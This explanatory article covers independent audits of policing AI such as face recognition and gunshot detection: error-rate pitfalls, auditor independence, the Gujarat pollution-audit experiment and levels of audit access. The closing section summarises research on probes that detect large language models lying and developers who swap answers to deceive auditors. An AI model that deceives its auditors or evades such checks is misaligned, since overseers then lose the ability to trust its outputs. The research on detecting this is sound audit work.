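# Independent audits of AI sold for policing and security: auditors, standards and access

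## What a third-party audit of security AI checks

Police forces, border agencies and the operators of schools, stadiums and hospitals buy products that use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out people, objects or places for an officer's attention. In a third-party audit, a body that does not make, sell, buy or use the product checks it against stated criteria. Independent bodies have long done similar work on children's toys, nursing homes and company accounts. Security AI presents two particular difficulties. Software that does well in a laboratory may do badly in a police van, and error rates are easy to misread because the people and events the software searches for are rare.

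### The products

Face recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template and scores how similar that template is to others on file. British police use it in several ways, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist, which is a set of images of people the police want to find, and alerts officers nearby. Retrospective face recognition takes a still image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, and returns the most similar faces in a database. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records. A few forces also let officers photograph someone in the street and run the search from a mobile app.

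Gunshot detectors are networks of microphones that locate a bang by comparing when the sound reached each one. With ShotSpotter, the most prominent brand, human reviewers listen to the audio before an alert goes to the police, usually within a minute, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*. AI weapons scanners are walk-through gates that measure how objects on a person disturb an electromagnetic field. Software then sorts the signals into likely weapons and harmless items.

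Crime prediction tools make predictions about people or places. Person-based tools use data to estimate who is more likely to commit a crime or fall victim to one, as Sarah Brayne of the University of Texas at Austin explained at a National Academies workshop (*Person-Based Predictive Policing*, 2025). Place-based tools use records of past incidents to mark small areas for patrol. Another speaker at the workshop described an early example that mapped squares 500 feet on a side.

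DNA-matching software analyses samples that contain several people's DNA or very little DNA. It calculates how much more probable the laboratory's readings are if a suspect contributed to the sample than if a stranger did. Police also use language models to draft reports. Draft One, from the US company Axon, uses a variant of ChatGPT to write them from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, it does not use the video and leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in.

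### Why a buyer cannot simply check for itself

Each of these products involves a vendor, a buying agency, an officer who acts on the output, and a person whom the product scans, scores or writes about. The person scanned, scored or written about has no contract with any of the others. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that companies making policing tools naturally put their police users first, while the community whose safety is at stake may want something different.

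A careful buyer could in principle look after that person's interests, since the agency also wants a product that works. But the agency can't get some of the facts it needs from ordinary use. To learn how often a live system misses wanted people, a force must know how many wanted people walked past, and normally nobody does. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), official guidance for police forces, gives only one way to measure this, which is to put known people, such as police staff, on a special watchlist, send them through the crowd and count the alerts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes large-scale tests of face recognition, but the College regards these as a starting point and makes each force responsible for working out how they relate to the algorithm it has deployed.

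Vendors also hold information back. ShotSpotter does not tell the New York Police Department (NYPD) exactly where its sensors are, as auditors learned while preparing the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* in 2023 and 2024. The company has a respectable reason, since an earlier privacy review had advised it not to share sensor locations, but this makes it harder for the NYPD to check the coverage it pays for. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists commercial confidentiality among the reasons firms may refuse to give information to assessors.

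The dispute over report-writing software is about records. EFF concluded that neither a police chief nor an independent researcher has any meaningful way to audit how officers use Axon's Draft One. The *Draft One User Guide*, however, lists audit trails, usage reports and a report on the retention of original AI drafts. An auditor with access to an original draft can at least compare it with the report the officer submitted, so what an audit can check depends largely on whether the agency keeps the drafts.

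Capacity is also a problem. Storer writes in *Who governs police AI?* that each of the 43 forces in England and Wales largely decides for itself how to buy, try out and deploy AI tools. In *New standards body needed to stop 'AI wild west' in policing* (2025), the law reform organisation JUSTICE proposes a central body that would set technical standards and help forces test products against them.

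### Kinds of check

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) introduces the standard vocabulary, which comes from international standards bodies. Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. In a first-party assessment, the supplier does the checking. In a second-party assessment, a customer does it or hires someone to do it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

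Writers on AI define "third-party auditor" differently. Raji and colleagues follow the convention that it is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, typically against standards set in advance. By that definition, the journalists and academics who exposed many faults in AI systems were doing oversight, which the paper values highly, but not audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts those same outsiders as third parties, and classes any auditor under contract to the developer as second-party. Because the labels vary, it is usually more informative to ask who commissioned a check and what criteria the checker used. For example, Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, is independent in that it neither sells nor uses face recognition, but the Home Office and national policing bodies, on the buyers' side, commissioned its tests to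 help forces configure their systems.

Testing, inspection, auditing, certification and accreditation also mean different things. A laboratory test follows a set procedure to measure a characteristic, such as the share of known faces that an algorithm finds, and yields a number without a verdict. An inspector examines a particular design, product or installation and decides whether it meets requirements, sometimes using professional judgement. For example, an inspector might look at how a police force has mounted and lit its cameras. An auditor systematically collects records, statements and other evidence and assesses how far they show that the requirements have been met. Certification is a third party's written statement, after a review of such evidence, that the requirements have been met. If the supplier issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Accreditation confirms that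 the laboratory or certification body is competent.

Unlike an audit, an impact assessment is about the open question of how a deployment might affect people. Raji and colleagues note that the organisation under assessment usually carries it out. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is also for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An impact assessment on a police force's website can be thorough and useful, but it is not evidence that anyone took measurements.

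### Algorithm, product, use and organisation

An audit can examine the algorithm, the configured product, the way officers use it, or the organisation that makes or runs it.

A laboratory checks an algorithm by running it on stored images or video and counting the errors, which is called a technology evaluation. The configured product is the algorithm plus everything the buyer sets or installs: the cameras and their location, the watchlist, and the score at which the system raises an alert. These can matter as much as the code. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers ran one algorithm on video from five street deployments in London and Cardiff. It recognised 84% of the known people on the worst day and 93% on the best. That gap was slightly wider than the gap between demographic groups, although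 the mix of people also differed from day to day.

To check how police use a system, auditors watch what officers do with an alert, including whether they compare the faces themselves, whom they stop and what happens next. This requires an operational evaluation, which tests the whole system where and as the police use it. The National Physical Laboratory excluded human review of matches from its Corsight evaluation. An audit of the organisation covers contracts, monitoring and responsibility. The New York City Comptroller's auditors did this kind of audit, using the NYPD's own records to check whether the department properly monitored ShotSpotter and reviewed its invoices.

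The search software used by the Police National Database shows how much results at these levels can differ. In tests for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), its algorithm, made by Cognitec, ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, using mostly good-quality photographs. The testers then set the same algorithm to return only matches scoring above 0.8 and searched for people who were not in the database. It wrongly returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. When the cut-off was 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but so did about 8% of the correct ones.

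Errors can also come from how officers use the software. POST links retrospective facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Storer describes what appears to be the same case: police arrested Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he says he has never visited. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, trains "super recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces. He says that Thames Valley has about 40 of them and consulted none before the arrest. If Neville is right, the force's procedure was at fault as well as the software, and testing the software on stored images could not have revealed the procedural fault.

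### Error rates and what they hide

Face recognition produces a similarity score for each comparison, and the match threshold is the score above which the system reports a possible match. Two rates then describe its accuracy:

- True positive identification rate (TPIR) = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the database.
- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches that return anyone ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database.

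In live use, each person who walks through the camera's field of view counts as one search, and the watchlist is the database.

A false positive identification rate (FPIR) means little without the threshold and watchlist size used to measure it. Lowering the threshold raises both the FPIR and the true positive identification rate (TPIR). In the Corsight tests, with a watchlist of 180,000 images, lowering it from 55 to 45 raised TPIR from 89.3% to 93.8% and FPIR from 0.17% to 1.20%, about seven times as high. A longer watchlist also gives more chances of a false match. At threshold 55, the National Physical Laboratory expects one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with 18,000 images on the list, and one per 57,000 with 1,800.

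With weapons scanners, too, catching more weapons means more false alarms. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in 2024 that a scanner made by the company Evolv missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

Most of a system's alerts can be wrong even when its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is very low. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. A system with an FPIR of 1 in 10,000 and a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 80% would produce, on average, about ten false alerts and four correct ones.

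| | People walking past | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 5 | 4 |
| Not on the watchlist | 99,995 | about 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 14 |

The system correctly flags 80% of the five people it should find, which gives four true alerts. It also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the 99,995 people it should ignore, which gives about ten false alerts. About 71% of the alerts therefore point to the wrong person. That figure is much higher than the one-in-10,000 error rate because it is a share of alerts, and there are far fewer alerts than passers-by. The College of Policing suggests that the false alert rate should be 1 in 1,000 or less in most scenarios. A system at that ceiling would produce about 100 false alerts in this crowd for the same four true ones.

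In real deployments, alerts have been mostly wrong in some cases and mostly right in others. Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London evaluated six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct, Storer reports. For 2024–25, POST counts ten false alerts among the force's 2,077, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%. Those figures imply roughly three million scanned faces and one true alert for about every 1,600 of them, compared with one for every 25,000 in the invented example. The low share of wrong alerts therefore reflects both a much lower FPIR and a crowd in which the system found wanted people far more often. A force that used the same software in a place with few wanted people could expect a higher share of wrong alerts. These figures also can't be used to calculate TPIR, because they leave out the wanted people who walked past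 without an alert.

The NYPD's contract for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, counts missed gunfire but not false alarms. Its formula divides the number of incidents ShotSpotter reported by that number plus the incidents it missed or wrongly dismissed. Every extra alert therefore raises the score slightly, even if it is a false alarm. ShotSpotter scored above 90% in all five boroughs in the first half of 2023, which met its target. In June of that year, officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed a shooting in 122 cases, or 13%. They classed 47 alerts as unfounded and could not confirm the other 771 either way. The NYPD does not accept confirmed shootings as a measure of how well the system performs.

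## Who audits, who pays, and what keeps an auditor independent

What an audit of a policing product can find depends partly on who starts it, who pays for it, what the auditor may ask to see, and who decides whether anyone else can read the results. An auditor restricted to the formula in the NYPD's ShotSpotter contract, for example, could only have reported that the system met its target. The New York City Comptroller's auditors, who work for an elected official outside the police department, were free to also look at confirmed shootings.

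### The kinds of auditor

The table gives the usual terms for seven kinds of auditor in Britain and the United States, though individual contracts vary.

| Auditor | Who starts the check and who pays | What the auditor can demand | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National measurement laboratory | Britain: the Home Office or police bodies commission the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). US: NIST runs its own publicly funded tests | Whatever the contract provides, or the developer chooses to submit | Britain: the Home Office and police bodies have published NPL's reports. US: NIST |
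| Data protection regulator | The regulator, often after a complaint; fees from organisations that handle personal data, plus public money | Documents and inspections, by legal notice | The regulator |
| Police inspectorate | The inspectorate or a minister; public money | Documents and entry to police premises | The inspectorate |
| Inspector general or city auditor | The office itself; public money | The agency's records | The office |
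| Commercial certification body | The vendor, which also pays | Whatever the certification contract provides | Mostly the vendor |
| University researchers | The researchers, usually with a grant, or a force that invites them | Nothing beyond freedom of information requests | The researchers, unless a contract restricts them |
| Journalists and campaign groups | Themselves, with money from readers, donors or foundations | Nothing beyond freedom of information requests | Themselves |

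Measurement laboratories count errors well, but they can miss errors that nobody has asked them to count. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST's regular face recognition tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League had found such differences in commercial products in its Gender Shades audit. NIST's tests had therefore missed for years that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

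NPL's customers also have a stake in the results. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) explains that the department, working with national policing bodies, commissioned NPL to test an Idemia algorithm for a planned national face-matching service. The department has also bought a new algorithm, and it published NPL's reports among its *Facial recognition technology tests*. Nothing suggests that NPL skewed its figures to please the department, and its findings on the existing police database were embarrassing. But a laboratory in this position answers its customer's questions, and other people may have different ones.

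A data protection regulator can compel an organisation to answer questions, but it has to know what to ask. Emily Keaney, deputy head of Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned only the week before of bias in the Police National Database's search algorithm. The ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Its remit is also mainly to check whether a force handles personal data lawfully, which overlaps with accuracy but is a different question from how often the software is wrong.

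Inspectors can examine what officers do with a match. After NPL's findings, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how law enforcement uses face recognition, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Without a laboratory of their own, inspectors must get error rates from someone else. City auditors are similarly limited in what they can check on the vendor's side, as the New York auditors found with ShotSpotter.

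Commercial certifiers check compliance with a standard, so their job doesn't include finding faults outside that standard. A separate accreditation system is meant to keep them competent and impartial.

Journalists and campaigners are the most likely to ask whether officials behaved well. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reported for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that forces had pressed to keep a system they knew to be biased because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Testing the software would not have uncovered this lobbying. But reporters and campaigners usually start investigating after a product is in use. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, warn that when external audits follow deployment, harmful effects can spread before anyone fixes the cause.

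### An audit from outside: Cambridge, 2022

*A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) gives some idea of how far an auditor can get with no contract and no cooperation. Evani Radiya-Dixit was a visiting fellow at the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, and a Rotary Foundation scholarship paid for the work. "Sociotechnical" means that the audit covered both the software and the people and rules around it. Radiya-Dixit drafted questions from official guidance, court rulings and research, then revised them after talking to 35 people in police organisations, government, universities and civil society.

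The finished scorecard has 41 yes/no questions on legal standards, technical reliability, human decision-making and oversight. They include whether a force published its software's performance across demographic groups before using it, and whether an ethics committee can veto the project. Each "yes" scores 1 point, with no partial credit. Radiya-Dixit used only public information and marked a question "no" if the public could not find the answer.

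All three deployments scored badly when their section scores are added together. South Wales Police's live face recognition trials of 2017–2019 scored 3 out of 41, and the Metropolitan Police's trials of 2016–2019 scored 1. South Wales Police's 2021–22 trial of a phone app scored 7, partly because the force had tested the app before using it operationally.

These totals are hard to interpret because a force that keeps an evaluation secret gets the same score as one that never did the evaluation. This happened to the Metropolitan Police on the question about bias, because it tested its software but did not publish the results. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since a force can raise its score by publishing, but a low total does not show how well the technology works. Radiya-Dixit also acknowledges that the method is weaker for retrospective searches, because the public can watch a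 live deployment in the street but not a search of stored photographs in an office.

The audit found things a laboratory would have had no reason to look for. Radiya-Dixit calculated from published minutes that 63% of those attending meetings of South Wales Police's "independent" ethics committee belonged to the force. The Metropolitan Police had often defended its system by citing NIST's results, but Radiya-Dixit pointed out that NIST had used high-quality standardised photographs, unlike the images from the street.

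An auditor can be independent of the police and still take a side on the technology. Radiya-Dixit supports a ban on police face recognition in public places, and includes a statement of personal commitments so that readers can allow for them. Radiya-Dixit also says that even a high score should not count as approval, which makes the audit useful to a campaigner or a court but less useful to a police force choosing between two systems.

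### How an auditor becomes dependent

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They also need the means to run and repeat tests, and institutions that will last long enough to keep doing so. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects the paper examines, local researchers often designed the tests while outsiders controlled the computers, the funding or access to the models. Projects that controlled the design but not those resources were at most partially independent.

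A laboratory testing live face recognition could easily be in the same position. It may write its own test plan but still need the force's cameras, the vendor's software and a large set of police photographs. A force that chooses the photographs can make the test easier, even if the laboratory does nothing wrong.

Money is the more familiar problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that making the fee contractually independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favourable finding. Their paper is about companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. These companies take part in evaluations voluntarily and negotiate each contract separately, often in strict confidence. Sometimes outsiders do not learn who the evaluator was.

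The scope of an audit can influence its findings as much as the fee can. Leaving out human review, as NPL did with Corsight, is a sensible way to test an algorithm on its own, but a police force would be overstating the result if it quoted it as evidence about its whole operation.

An auditor's independence also depends on who controls the report. Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. Google, for example, dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, according to Raji and colleagues. Companies can also use a published audit method in ways its creators never intended. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, said its product was 100% accurate for all demographic groups under the American Civil Liberties Union's method. Raji and colleagues point out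 that this claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had obtained its face images.

Police AI differs from the textbook case in that the police force buying the product, rather than the vendor, often pays for the test. This removes the vendor's most direct hold over the auditor, but the force has conflicting interests of its own. It wants to know if a product will embarrass it, and it also wants to defend a product it has already chosen.

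### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Most arguments about auditor independence rest on scandals and plausible stories about incentives, but there is one good experiment, from a quite different field. Over two years, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat bought their pollution audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

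Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. For the plants in the study, a certified private firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose the firm and paid it. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

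The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
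- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. These colleges did not compete for the same audits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the emissions auditors had reported with actual chimney emissions under both systems.

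| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in auditors' reports over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

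In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution when the plant was not paying it, so the higher readings were not simply a result of better auditors moving to the better-paid work. Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

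Every plant in the new system got all four parts, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the results. Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforce one another. An auditor who was only paid a higher fee could still take a side payment, and one who only faced re-checks would still have a reason to be known as lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

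### What carries over to police AI

The finding about how auditors behave seems likely to apply to AI audits too. The same firms, with the same staff and qualifications, reported differently when someone else appointed, paid and checked them. Gujarat's existing certificates and rotation rules had not produced this change, which is a reason to be cautious about AI auditor schemes that rely on credentials alone.

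Random assignment would be harder to apply to police AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, but in Britain one laboratory, NPL, has done the prominent police tests. It evaluated face recognition for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces in 2023, and later tested the Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight algorithms. Somebody would have to build up other competent laboratories before auditors could be assigned at random.

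Pollution limits are also legally binding, while the College of Policing's ceiling on false alerts is only guidance. Two crews at the same chimney measure nearly the same thing, but a street test repeated a fortnight later would involve a different crowd in different light. Tests on stored images should be easier to re-check than the chimney readings in Gujarat were, because a second laboratory could run the same version of the software on the same pictures and expect almost exactly the same scores.

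Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, but with police AI the likelier risk is that an auditor accurately measures something chosen to give a convenient result. Repeating the measurement would not catch that. The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. Honest reports about a face recognition system would change much less if nobody had the power to act on them.

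### Proposals for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues studied audits in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and divided audit design into five questions: what triggers an audit and what it covers; who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate; what access and legal protection auditors get; who sets their qualifications and methods; and what must happen afterwards, such as publication. Some fields use public inspectors and others use private bodies, but every system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outsiders checking AI mostly lack. They conclude that requiring audits without attention to these details is unlikely to hold anyone to account.

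To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties publicly and to keep auditing separate from consultancy. Anyone moving between an auditor and a company it audits should first wait through a cooling-off period. No audit firm should earn a large share of its income from one client; in other fields the usual warning threshold is 10% or 15% of annual fees. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit. They also favour standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

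These rules would help people judge an audit, but most of them still let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Judging by the Gujarat evidence, that arrangement is the part most worth changing. Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the businesses that use AI in high-stakes settings. They call for urgent research and for progress by the end of 2026, but they endorse no particular funding model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

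For police AI, the closest equivalent to Gujarat's system would be a fund that vendors or police forces pay into. An outside body would spend the money, choose the laboratory and own the report. That body could not be the department buying the software, which rules out the most obvious candidate in Britain.

### Grading one police test

A label such as "independent testing" can cover many different arrangements. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales and using the lowest grade as the overall result.

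| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and product share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review themselves | The same AI model and tools | The product's own account of itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version, with shared tools or hosting | Ordinary logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party engages and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
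| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware that can prove which software produced them |

The scale for shared components, which is the unfamiliar one, matters when an auditor uses AI to check AI, because similar systems tend to make the same mistakes. If the product and the checker each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When each misses 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 1% of faults. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. At a correlation of 1, both miss 10%, the same share as with no second check.

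The lowest grade is used because one weak point is enough to undermine an audit. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the provider can still hide a fault if the auditor relies on logs that the provider can rewrite. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate the percentage of faults that different arrangements would catch. In their model, an in-house team with different technology and secure records catches far more than an outside firm using the product's own model family. They chose the values behind these percentages, so the results illustrate their argument and don't measure any real audit.

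The 2023 police test is a fair case on which to try the scheme. The Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding in August 2021, according to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2023). NPL was invited to submit a proposal, and at the end of that year it won a contract to test live, retrospective and phone-based face recognition for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. The forces already knew from NIST that the algorithm performed well in the laboratory, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. They wanted to know how it performed in operational conditions and whether its results differed by race, age or sex.

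The test scores 2 on control. NPL is a separate organisation, but it was engaged by the forces whose systems it tested. A 3 seems too generous, even though the software's vendor did not pay, because the forces wanted to use the product and were not in the position of a regulator or an insurer.

It could score 3 on shared components, because checking matches against a list of who was in each picture takes arithmetic rather than another AI model. The score would fall if the testers relied on the force's camera feed to establish who had walked past, since a fault in the feed could cause both the system and the test to miss the same person.

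If the force or the vendor could have edited the output files before NPL analysed them, the evidence grade is 1, and so is the overall result. An evidence grade of 2 would be reasonable if the records were signed and witnessed, or if the files went straight to NPL and stayed there. The overall result cannot exceed 2 in any case because of who engaged the laboratory, and reaching 3 would require someone else to pay for the work. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest 2 on every scale as a provisional minimum for high-risk systems, so better record-keeping could be enough to meet it.

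The scheme doesn't quite fit this exercise because it was designed for AI agents, which act with limited supervision. Its designers say that a classifier producing a score for a human to decide on needs only a conventional audit, and face recognition as British police describe it is close to that kind of classifier. The grade also doesn't cover whether the test measured the right thing, so a laboratory could score 3 on everything and still measure something of no use to the people walking past the camera.

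### The case for letting the police commission the test

Police forces and vendors can reasonably answer that outsiders often do not know how officers work or what a custody photograph looks like, and rarely get access to the system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on audits that look at how an AI system's parts and surroundings fit together. Developers of the audited system took part in 47% of them, often because auditors needed access to data or models. Experts in the field of use took part in 45%, often because someone had to judge what a result meant in practice. In one radiology example, a radiologist and a data scientist had to work together to review every case the AI had got wrong.

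The British record supports the point about access. NPL's tests for the Home Office measured the false matches that the police database's algorithm produces for Black and Asian people. Radiya-Dixit, working from public documents in 2022, could not produce such figures for retrospective searches. The Home Office commissioned NPL's tests and still received unfavourable results, so a paid auditor does not always please the client.

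But expertise and access do not have to come from the party under audit. The Gujarat experiment kept the same pool of audit firms and changed the terms they worked under. Where specialists are scarce, Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that a person who has recently worked for the company could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor, while a lead auditor without that tie takes responsibility for the conclusions. A former detective could likewise advise a laboratory on watchlists without choosing what it tests or editing what it reports.

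Access is harder to replace. A Gujarat plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so an auditor it had not chosen could still expect to be let in. A laboratory testing face recognition under contract has only the access its contract grants, and a police force or vendor that dislikes the terms can decline to sign.

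## What access an audit needs and how auditors get it

An auditor's access can range from a copy of the manual to permission to read the source code and question the engineers. Each kind of access reveals only some faults, so the access an auditor needs depends on the faults they are looking for.

### What each kind of access can show

| What the auditor gets | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
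|---|---|---|
| Documents only, such as manuals, contracts and the vendor's test reports | The vendor tested an older version than the one the force bought | Software that does not work as the manual describes |
| Black-box queries: the auditor submits inputs and sees the final answers | More false matches for one ethnic group | A rare failure that none of the test images triggers |
| Scores and thresholds | A threshold that suits one group but produces many false matches for another | The reason one group's faces score higher |
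| White-box inspection of code and model parameters | An undocumented step in a calculation | Officers who accept every match without looking |
| Training and test data | The vendor trained and tested the software on some of the same photographs | A badly placed or badly lit camera in the street |
| Deployment logs | Officers ran searches at a lower threshold than policy allows | Wanted people who walked past without an alert |
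| Staff interviews | Supervisors press officers to act on weak matches | How often the software is wrong |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "grey-box" for partial access to a system's workings, such as the scores behind a yes-or-no answer, and "outside-the-box" for access to documents, data and deployment details. They also class access to source code as outside-the-box, but software testers usually call it white-box, and the table uses the testers' term.

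Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access will miss too much. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't study the parts separately, for example to learn whether a good result comes from the model or from a filter after it. A developer who knows the test cases can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more directly by using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output.

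Cen and Alur (2024) argue for black-box testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They regard it as the minimum for an informative audit, because the auditor examines the system itself rather than a description of it. The same method works however the system is built, and it exposes the vendor to less risk than revealing the system's internal workings would. They also consider the results certain to match how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the vendor connects the auditor to the version the police use, with the same settings.

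The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than the minimum access. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to publish what access they had. Readers who know that a laboratory saw only outputs can at least tell which faults in the table it could not have found.

### When more data can replace deeper access

Vendors and auditors mostly argue about how much access an auditor may have to a system's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines whether an auditor with less access could make up for it with more data (the number of queries or responses the auditor can use) or more computing power, by varying all three together.

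The researchers use a small neural network, called a probe, to stand in for an auditor. They choose what the probe should measure and how to score its performance. They then train it under every combination of the three resources and test it on material not used in training. Access increases in steps, from the model's final answer to the raw score behind it and then to the model's internal layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They measure compute as the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They run each combination 64 times to separate real effects from chance.

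The researchers then draw curves through the combinations of access and data that perform equally well. An auditor can trade one for the other if a curve joins "little access, lots of data" to "deep access, little data", but data can't replace access if adding more never leads to a curve with better performance.

In the first experiment, the probe estimated a model's "fairness gap", the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, going from few queries to many cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs gains little from deeper access.

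The second experiment tested whether a probe could detect a dishonest developer who received a query and sent back the model's answer to a different one, chosen to look plausible. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last internal layer added another 0.06 and the first internal layer another 0.05. Extra data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but mainly when the probe had access to more than the final answer.

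The third experiment tested how well the probe detected lies by four large language models. It averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Adding deeper layers improved the result by almost nothing. For one of the four models, Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers, so a rule that suits one product may not suit another. Even with full access and all the data, the probe's average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in its training data.

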